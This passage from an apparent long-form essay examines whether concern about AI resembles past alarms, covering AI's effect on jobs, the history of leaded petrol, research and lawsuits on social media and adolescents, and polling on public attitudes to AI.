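The most serious reason to expect a different outcome this time is that AI might be able to do the new tasks too. Displaced workers of the past could move into new occupations because machines such as the power loom could not do that work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the continued employment and rising real wages of earlier periods to "the generality of human capability". If AI became just as general, and cheaper, companies could use it for new tasks as soon as they appeared. Demand for goods could then keep growing without creating much demand for workers. Something similar happened to horses. Their numbers grew during the railway age, because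 people needed them to carry goods to and from the stations, and collapsed once motor vehicles could do that work as well.

Economists often reply that people can find useful work even if machines are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 10 contracts or answer 100 letters, while a person can draft 1 contract or answer 20 letters. For each contract drafted, the AI system answers 10 fewer letters and the person answers 20 fewer. If computing capacity is scarce, it makes sense for AI to draft the contracts and people to answer the letters.

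This guarantees people useful work, but not enough pay to live on. If computing costs $10 an hour and AI can answer 20 letters for $2, an employer who can buy more computing won't pay more than $2 an hour to a person who answers 20 letters an hour. If computing falls to $1 an hour, the limit falls to 20 cents. High wages would then depend on computing staying expensive, or on work that AI cannot do or that customers want a person to do.

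Some human work may last a long time. As AI makes some parts of a job cheap, the remaining parts can become more valuable, as the demand for radiologists suggests. People may also go on preferring human nurses, teachers and actors. The first argument assumes that AI will remain unable to do some tasks, which is the point in dispute. The second is stronger, though nobody knows how many workers such preferences could support.

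The recovery in Esposito and Zhang's model relies on a similar assumption. In the model, every task AI performs still takes some paid human time to check and correct, and every new product needs paid staff to maintain it. An AI system that could check its own work and run a new business would remove much of the reason for working hours to recover.

Past experience cannot settle whether jobs will recover from AI as they did after earlier waves of automation, because no earlier machine could learn new occupations in general. The hiring records of new companies may provide an early sign. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which business formation rose by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI can help with starting a company. But they found no effect in payroll data up to early 2026, and some recent research suggests that start-ups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people. If new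 companies keep multiplying but hire very few workers, a recovery will look less likely.

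## Leaded petrol, a warning that was dismissed and proved right

Leaded petrol is one of the clearest examples of a correct warning that was dismissed. In 1922, before it went on sale, scientists warned that it would spread lead, a known poison, through city streets. Drivers around the world used it for most of the century, and the lead from their exhausts damaged children's brains.

### A poison goes on sale

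In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted to build more powerful cars than its rival Ford. An engine gets more power from petrol by compressing it harder, but the petrol of the time ignited too early under higher compression and made the engine knock. On 9 December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at GM's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped the knock. The additive cost about a penny a gallon. GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, named the product "Ethyl", which avoided the word "lead".

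Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous and built up in the body. The physician Alice Hamilton had made her name with a study that found over 500 cases of lead poisoning in Illinois industry. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the U.S. Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. A director at the service opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and proposed relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked about safety, Midgley admitted that the company had no experimental data but was confident that nobody would be able to detect lead in the average street. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reconstructed this exchange from government archives. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

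GM then paid the U.S. Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. GM and its partners had just formed the Ethyl Corporation, which by August 1924 was asking for the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. The bureau agreed. Its staff avoided the word "lead" in their own letters in case the press saw them.

That October, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Of the 49 people in the tetraethyl lead plant, five died within days and 35 others fell seriously ill. Workers had already died at two other plants, and historians' counts of the deaths at all three range from 13 to 19. Midgley blamed careless workers. He washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to persuade them that it was harmless, though he had needed a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

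New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines reported, based on animal experiments, that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Hamilton objected that the experimenters had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate as it would in a city.

### The conference and the committee

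The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and industry speakers argued that all progress carried some risk. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had earlier turned down GM's offer to pay him to study the additive because the terms gave him too little freedom. He predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Hamilton pointed out that nobody could control conditions across the whole country, even if a company could control them in a factory.

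Most of the public health experts did not support a ban without firmer proof of harm. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health argued that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisonings. But that was a short time for a poison that accumulates slowly, and hardly anyone had been looking for cases. Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. A week before the conference, he had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted the public to stop using lead, but feared for human progress under such restrictions.

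The industry also claimed, falsely, that lead had no substitute. Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, showed that blending 10 to 20 percent ethyl alcohol into petrol also stopped knock, and that Midgley himself had written about such blends in 1922. Alcohol was probably less profitable, however, and estimates of its cost varied widely. Midgley had put alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while Ford told a member of the Surgeon General's committee that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents. The conference adjourned after a day without examining the alternatives.

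The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while this committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and studied 252 men, including some from two factories with heavy lead dust. It compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not. Some of the men had damaged red blood cells, but none showed obvious signs of poisoning. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the government regulated sales.

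The committee's estimate of how much lead people would breathe relied on a test by the Ethyl Corporation, which suggested that most of the lead stayed in the engine. One member estimated that people would likely be exposed to about 0.02 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per cubic metre of air. In 1977, when refiners had already begun to reduce lead, Philadelphia's air contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms per cubic metre, at least 65 times as much. Traffic had grown a great deal by then, but the committee had foreseen that wider use might change the result. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research, which was never done.

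### Kehoe's rule

The industry's chief scientific witness in 1925 was Robert Kehoe, a young University of Cincinnati researcher whom GM had hired after workers died in Dayton. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes Kehoe's rule that only hard evidence of harm counts, not conjecture. In practice, a product stays in use until somebody shows that it has hurt people, and in the meantime the industry regulates itself.

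Henderson wanted the opposite rule, that nobody should sell such a substance until it was "proved harmless". Taken literally, this would stop almost everything, because no study can exclude every small or delayed effect. Kehoe's rule sounds more reasonable, especially after the poor evidence offered against novels and comic books, but it works only if the harm shows up fairly soon and somebody independent is looking for it. Lead did its damage slowly and without obvious symptoms, and for decades almost nobody independent was studying it.

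Kettering set up a laboratory in Cincinnati with an initial $130,000 from the Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and GM. Its director, Kehoe, was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) reports that industry funded and carried out all the research on tetraethyl lead for the next 40 years. Kehoe's rule required critics to prove harm, but they had no money for research, and the companies that could fund it had little reason to look for harm.

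Kehoe's mistakes lasted a long time because no outsiders were checking his work. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics objected that everyone in the plant had been exposed, so he went to a farming village in Mexico. He found lead there too, but the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe also held that the body could cope with lead below a threshold of 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood for adults and 60 for children.

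People who reported problems often met resistance. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop claiming that leaded petrol was dangerous. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had suffered lead poisoning. The lead industry offered him research money and, when he refused it, threatened to sue him.

### Patterson and Needleman

The first serious scientific challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, his equipment and his hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory. He later measured lead in old ice from Greenland and fish from the deep Pacific. In 1965 he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Caltech's *Getting Lead Out* reports his estimate that people carried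 up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors.

Patterson's results undermined Kehoe's main argument. Kehoe had found lead in everyone he tested. Patterson showed that these levels, though typical, were unnaturally high because industry had contaminated everyone. This did not in itself prove that the levels were harmful, and Patterson had little direct evidence about health.

Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publication so that others could demolish it. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field. Patterson said that visitors from the Ethyl Corporation tried to buy his support with research money (Needleman, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*). He refused, and afterwards lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

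The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman supplied stronger evidence of harm. A blood test can miss earlier exposure because lead stays in the blood for only a limited time, but it stays in teeth longer. Needleman and his colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren and compared the lead in them with the children's intelligence and behaviour. In 1979 they reported that, after allowing for differences such as family background, children with more lead scored about 5 points lower on IQ tests, though none had obvious lead poisoning.

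The industry dismissed a difference of 5 IQ points as small. It would hardly be noticeable in one child, but it matters a great deal across a population. If IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 percent of children score below 70 and the same share score above 130. Lowering every score by 5 points raises the share below 70 to 4.8 percent and cuts the share above 130 to 1 percent.

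A study of this kind cannot rule out every other difference between the children or separate lead in petrol from lead in paint, but researchers in other countries later found similar results. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and an advisory council to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed the accusation. A law firm that represented the Ethyl Corporation prompted a second inquiry in 1991, which also ended in his favour. Needleman's own account of part of this history is not neutral, but Kovarik also describes both episodes.

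### The phase-out and the damage

American regulators began to remove lead from petrol before Needleman published his study. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhaust, and GM planned to meet the standard with catalytic converters, but lead ruins them. In 1972 the EPA also proposed a limit on health grounds. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public.

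The Ethyl Corporation and DuPont sued, and in 1974 a court set the EPA's limits aside. The full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976. It held that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act before anyone had proved actual harm, which in effect rejected Kehoe's rule. The average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and by 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams.

Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Reductions in other sources of lead, such as solder in food cans, may explain some of this decline, but blood lead also fell in many other countries as they phased out leaded petrol. In 1978 American children's average blood lead was 15 micrograms per decilitre, a quarter of Kehoe's threshold for children. Later research found damage at 5 micrograms or less and no level that was clearly safe.

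Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates how much IQ Americans lost to lead. It uses national blood surveys for people born since the 1970s and records of leaded petrol use to estimate the exposure of older people, then applies a published relationship between blood lead and IQ. It estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children, and that the total loss was about 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person. The figures for older people are less certain, and the total includes lead from paint and other sources. Even if petrol caused only half of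 the loss, that would be about 412 million IQ points.

### Whether anyone could have known in 1925

At the time, the alarm had much in common with a panic. Newspapers wrote about "looney gas". Henderson wildly exaggerated when he told reporters that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passers-by. In November 1924 a *New York Times* editorial called continued production "the scientific view of the matter, as opposed to the sentimental". Decades later, Howard still referred to the "hysteria" of the period. Public concern faded after the committee's report, as it does after a panic, while lead levels in the air kept rising.

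Even at the time, this alarm had better evidence behind it than the warnings about novels or radio thrillers. Lead was a proven poison, and the amount released could be estimated. In 1925 Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, calculated that 15 billion gallons of leaded petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country's streets. But nobody could yet say how much of it people would absorb. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, the means to measure such small quantities became widely available only around 1970.

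The refinery deaths proved that the concentrated additive could kill, but not that traces of it in exhaust would harm a child. The *Times* reasonably pointed out that nobody had banned explosives just because they were dangerous to make. But the deaths did show that the companies' safety assurances were unreliable.

Those assurances came largely from people with a financial interest. Henderson complained publicly that the Ethyl Corporation was paying for the government's study, though outsiders did not know about Hayhurst's consultancy. An observer could have concluded that nobody had shown the product to be safe, even without being able to predict the loss of IQ points. That was reason enough to pay for independent research and seriously consider alcohol as an alternative before letting sales resume.

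The case of leaded petrol shows that experts and officials can wrongly dismiss a sound warning, but not how often they do. The European Environment Agency's claim that false alarms are comparatively rare needs separate examination. The comparison with AI is also limited because doctors had studied lead poisoning for centuries before anyone put lead in petrol. Henderson and Hamilton only had to argue that lead from car exhaust would also poison people. People who warn that humans could lose control of AI have no comparable record of past cases, so they must rely more on theory and on experiments with current systems.

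## Social media and adolescents, an alarm still in dispute

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite social media. Some see worry about teenagers and Instagram as the latest technopanic, following those over radio thrillers and video games. Others see it as a sound warning that governments heeded too late, as they did with leaded petrol. Researchers still disagree about which view is right, but more than 20 countries have already restricted children's access to social media or plan to, according to an AFP count in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*.

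### The case for harm

In 2017 the American psychologist Jean Twenge warned that smartphones and social media had caused a sudden decline in teenagers' mental health. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, developed the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He claimed that between about 2010 and 2015 phones replaced much of children's play and time with friends, and that this led to lost sleep, constant comparison with others, poor concentration and addiction. He argued that children should not have social media accounts before 16.

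The argument starts from a real trend. In a large American government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2011 to 29 percent in 2021. The rise coincided with the spread of smartphones, but doctors also began screening more teenagers for depression in those years, and young people may have become more willing to admit to it.

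Haidt also relies on the observations of people who spend time with teenagers. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in his newsletter After Babel, cites a 2025 survey in which 44 percent of American parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. Parents can notice changes that a questionnaire misses, but mothers in Scarsdale were just as sure that radio was harming their children.

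### Small correlations in large surveys

In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. They ran the analysis in thousands of reasonable ways so that the result would not depend on one convenient choice of method. Use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as strong a negative association with well-being.

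Twenge and Haidt objected that this figure combined social media with television and other technology, and girls with boys. With two colleagues they reanalysed the surveys in 2022 and found associations of 0.11 to 0.24 between social media use and poor mental health among girls. Even an association of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in mental health, but it is several times stronger than the potato comparison suggests.

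Neither analysis shows what causes what. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024, argued that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more often, or differently. Studies that follow the same children over time can help separate these explanations. One such study compared young Britons' social media use at ages 11 and 14 with their emotional problems and self-harm at 14 and 17. After adjusting for earlier mental health and for family and peer relationships, it found no significant associations, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on social media and mental health*. Those children were born between 2000 and 2002, so they turned 14 before TikTok existed.

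In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) followed Australians aged 12 to 18 and looked at early, middle and late adolescence separately. EducationHQ's *Social media most harmful for younger adolescents landmark study reveals* reports that the harm was greatest among the youngest. If so, a survey that averages over all teenagers will understate the risk to 12-year-olds.

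### Facebook's arrival, and people who quit

The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found stronger causal evidence in Facebook's early history. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other American colleges in stages. In a 2022 article, they compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting. This removes the effects of national trends and permanent differences between colleges. Mental health worsened when Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as when people lose a job. But the students were mostly adults, and Facebook then had no phone app or endless stream of videos.

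Other economists, led by Hunt Allcott, paid people to stop using a platform and compared them with people who kept using it or stopped only briefly. The table gives the results of both kinds of study in standard deviations.

| What changed | Effect on mental health or well-being |
|---|---|
| Facebook arrived at a college, from 2004 | 0.085 worse |
| Users quit Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | 0.09 better |
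| Users quit Facebook for six weeks, 2020 | 0.06 better |
| Users quit Instagram for six weeks, 2020 | 0.04 better |

All four are small and point to harm. The experiments could err in either direction. People know they have quit and may expect to feel better, which would inflate the benefit. But their friends are still online, so quitting may leave them lonelier than if everyone stopped together. The college study avoids this problem because Facebook reached a whole campus at once.

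Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, criticise reviewers who trust experiments over other evidence and conclude that the concern is overstated. An experiment on individuals can show what happens when one person leaves social media, but Haidt claims that it changed childhood even for children who don't use it.

### What an average can hide

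A small average effect may still matter. Suppose the worst-off 10 percent of teenagers need treatment for depression. If distress follows a bell curve and everyone's rises by 0.085 standard deviations, the share distressed enough to need treatment rises to about 11.6 percent, or 16 more teenagers in every thousand. Susan Sawyer, one of Vijayakumar's co-authors, told EducationHQ that social media is one of the risks that have smaller effects but reach a larger group.

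The effect may also vary between teenagers. If social media makes 10 teenagers in 100 worse off by half a standard deviation, a substantial harm, and leaves the other 90 unchanged, the average effect is only 0.05 standard deviations. If another 10 benefit by the same amount, the average is zero. In a small Dutch study from 2020, researchers questioned 63 adolescents several times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46 percent tended to feel better, 10 percent tended to feel worse and the rest felt no different.

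Defenders of almost any alarm could say that the average hides a vulnerable minority, so they need evidence that the minority exists. For social media, there is some evidence. In the college study, the harm was greatest among students whose background already put them at higher risk of mental illness. There are also individual cases. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner who died by suicide in 2017. An inquest attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content".

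Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also suggest uneven harm. In 2021 the former employee Frances Haugen released some of the company's research. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure referred to girls who already had such problems and relied on their own view of the cause. According to court filings made public in 2025, Meta had also run a study in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and later said the method was flawed. A one-week study would not have settled much, but outside researchers could not judge it while Meta kept it private.

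### The American trials

In the United States, thousands of young people, school districts and states have sued social media platforms. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand. In New Mexico a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, and the judge later ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

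In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every state and territory. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Jones, 2026) reports that $5 billion of this depends on similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day by default and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. But Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* points out that personalised recommendations remain the default.

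None of this resolves the scientific dispute. The Los Angeles jury decided whether two companies had been negligent towards one person, and she could have suffered serious harm even if the average effect on teenagers were zero. A company may settle because a trial is expensive and the outcome uncertain.

### Age limits and their first results

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Indonesia and Malaysia set their own limits at 16 in 2026, and Britain plans one for 2027. The European Commission proposed in September to bar under-13s from having accounts and allow 13- and 14-year-olds limited use under parental supervision, according to Segye Ilbo's *호주서 시작된 청소년 SNS 규제… 세계 각국으로 확산*.

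Courts have begun to examine these laws. France's Constitutional Council blocked an age limit of 15 as an unnecessary and disproportionate restriction on free expression, and the government is redrafting it. Australia's High Court heard two challenges in November, one from Reddit. Tuổi Trẻ's *Úc tính phương án mạng xã hội riêng cho trẻ em* reports that no ruling is likely before early 2027.

The first official results from Australia are modest. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares surveys of families taken just before the law took effect and about three months after. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Half of those who still had one said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. The share of children using social media in some way fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 percent,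 according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*.

Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, but this is almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful. If giving it up improved a child's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, a fall of 4.4 percentage points in use would raise the average by less than 0.005 standard deviations, far too little for a follow-up survey of about 1,000 families to detect.

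Some early changes may have larger effects later. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, which could ease the pressure to join. But the share of parents unaware that their child had used it in the past four weeks rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent, so the law may have led some children to hide their use.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared teenagers just below 16 with those just above it. The two groups should be much alike apart from the law, so the law would probably explain a sudden difference in social media use at the age limit. They found no clear difference among 408 participants, and more than 85 percent of the under-16s still used the restricted platforms. But they had planned their sample to detect a fall in daily use from 90 to 45 percent,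 and could easily have missed a moderate one.

Regulating design instead of access has not clearly worked either. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) finds that governments generally favor safety rules for platforms over outright bans. Britain introduced such rules in July 2025. Its regulator, Ofcom, found no significant change in how many children came across harmful material over the first nine months, according to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms*.

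### Research that arrives too late

Orben and Matias argue that science is too slow to hold technology companies to account. They describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and data. The scientists cannot produce good evidence of cause and effect in time, so governments struggle to regulate and companies have even less reason to study safety. Products also change weekly, so a finding may be out of date before publication. In the University of Cambridge's account of the paper, Matias says that some executives have allegedly demanded causal evidence before funding safety research while declining to pay for that evidence. Robert Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol placed a similar burden of proof on critics.

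It is notable that Orben makes this argument, because her own work is among the best evidence against the stronger claims of harm. She and Matias do not ask governments to assume that a technology is dangerous. They propose several changes:

- Public registries would collect reports of harm, much as crash reports inform car safety. Existing records, such as those of deaths, could note whether AI or another digital technology was involved.
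- Under a "minimum viable evidence" system, panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence justifies testing a remedy. Researchers would test remedies while they were still studying the harm.
- Companies that obstructed independent research and hid their own safety tests would face a lower threshold.
- An independent body would rank products by their potential for harm, as already happens with chemicals, to reward safer designs.

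Registries of harm do not show how many people used a product without trouble, or what would have happened to the victims otherwise. An eighteenth-century registry for novels would have collected many reports of elopements, and Fredric Wertham could have supplied hundreds of reports about comics. Registries are therefore more useful for deciding what to study than for proving a cause. The lower threshold for secretive companies is easier to defend, because it removes the advantage of keeping evidence from the public.

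Orben and Matias apply the same argument to generative AI, which companies have released to millions of people before completing basic safety tests. Mansfield, Ghai, Przybylski and colleagues have a related worry about the coming wave of research on AI and children. In *From social media to artificial intelligence* (2025), they want researchers to correct the recurring faults in studies of social media first.

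### Deciding before the evidence is in

When the decisions about social media mattered most, nobody could tell whether the concern was a panic, meaning out of proportion to the harm. Facebook reached colleges in 2004, and the best study of its arrival there appeared 18 years later. A child who was 13 in 2012, when smartphones were spreading fast, was 25 when Haidt's book came out. Research has since narrowed the range of plausible average effects, but both sides can still find support in it.

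A government in this position has to compare two possible mistakes. If it waits and the harm is real, another generation of teenagers grows up with it. If it imposes an age limit and the harm is slight, children lose a way to talk to friends and take part in public life, and users of all ages may have to prove how old they are. The better choice depends on how likely the harm is, how bad each mistake would be, and how easily the government could reverse it.

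Governments can also introduce policies in ways that produce evidence. Australia applied its limit to the whole country on one day, which left no region for comparison. If it had started in a few randomly chosen regions, researchers could have compared children there with children elsewhere, and groups of friends would have left the platforms together. This would have delayed protection for some children, but it would have tested Haidt's claim far better than paying individuals to quit.

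## Whether public concern about AI behaves like a moral panic

In an October 2026 poll, 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society, and candidates in that autumn's midterm elections argued about data centres. Concern on this scale could be a moral panic or a sensible response to danger. Surveys and news reports provide evidence on four of the five markers of a panic: concern, volatility, consensus and hostility. The fifth, disproportion, is much harder to judge.

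### A jump in concern that has lasted

The American polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, with the age groups reported in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

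| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern among all adults rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has hardly moved since. The latest change, from 50 to 52 percent, is small enough to be chance. But since 2023 concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. A sudden rise followed by a decline is typical of a volatile panic. The older group fits that pattern fairly well, but the under-30s don't, because their concern has kept growing.

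ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and news coverage became much darker over the following months. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues date the change to February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. By June, *Time* had put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues blame such coverage for feeding the panic, but people were also trying out a product that could write a passable essay in seconds. The surveys can't separate the effect of the headlines from that of the product.

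Other polls show more movement. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. In 2025, an observer could reasonably have thought the panic was passing.

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure is higher than Gallup's partly because Quinnipiac offered no middle option, whereas 52 percent of Gallup's respondents said AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

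In Grady and Castro's cycle, fear of a new tool subsides once the public has used it. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Concern did not fall over that period, and it rose most among adults under 30, a majority of whom use chatbots. It may still fade, as opposition to novels did after several decades.

### Agreement across parties, ages and countries

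Concern about AI is widespread enough in the United States to count as consensus. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats, but Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found the parties about equally concerned in June 2025. It reported that 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, up from 31 percent in 2021, as were 50 percent of Republicans, down nine points since 2023.

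More recent polls on other questions show larger differences between the parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans hold that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The parties may be moving apart again now that President Trump opposes a slowdown, but the difference may instead reflect the question's wording, since the survey series had not asked it before. The parties do agree about control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

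People agree less about which dangers are serious. An ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll in October 2026 asked about several possible consequences of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the percentages who considered each a high risk:

| Possible consequence | High risk (%) |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73 |
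| Loss of many jobs | 65 |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62 |
| Greater economic inequality | 54 |
| Human extinction | 33 |

People can worry about hacking without believing that AI will cause human extinction, so the 57 percent who called AI bad for society do not necessarily fear extinction.

The same poll found that 50 percent of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, while 42 percent thought it was good for society. Critics of novels and radio likewise tended to worry about other people rather than themselves, and some of today's respondents may be doing the same. But a person can, without contradiction, find a chatbot useful and expect it to put other people out of work.

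Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi compared 25 countries in *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025). In the median country, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally. About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country.

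Concern about AI varies with age far more in some countries than in others. In Greece, 59 percent of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were also more likely to be excited. In South Korea, for example, 39 percent of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. This gives some support to the view that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar, although enthusiasts may follow news about AI more closely.

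Concern can also be widespread without being a priority. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). AI still ranked ahead of immigration and energy security.

### Protests, data centres and property damage

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) collects press reports of that year's backlash against AI. American students booed speakers who mentioned AI at graduation ceremonies, and people protested in India, Britain and France. In Amsterdam, activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction. In Montréal, vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute. Mila was an odd target, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

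A few attacks on property are weak evidence of public opinion, but opposition to data centres is common. In the October poll, 66 percent of Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community, including 81 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans. Luccioni and LaCroix list San Francisco, New York State and Thailand among the places that have temporarily halted construction. Data centres also became an issue in close races in Ohio and Michigan, where some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the White House, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

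Much of this opposition does not depend on fear of AI. A large data centre can strain the local electricity grid and water supply, and residents would object to a factory that did the same. But national opposition is just six points lower than local opposition, so many people must object to more than having a data centre nearby, whether their concern is AI, the companies or the demand for electricity.

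The evidence of hostility towards the companies is clearer. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent in one year. Yet these businesses are unusual folk devils, Stanley Cohen's term for the people a society blames in a moral panic. The mods and rockers he studied were young people with little influence, whereas the largest AI companies have the money and political access to answer their critics.

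### Why polls cannot measure disproportion

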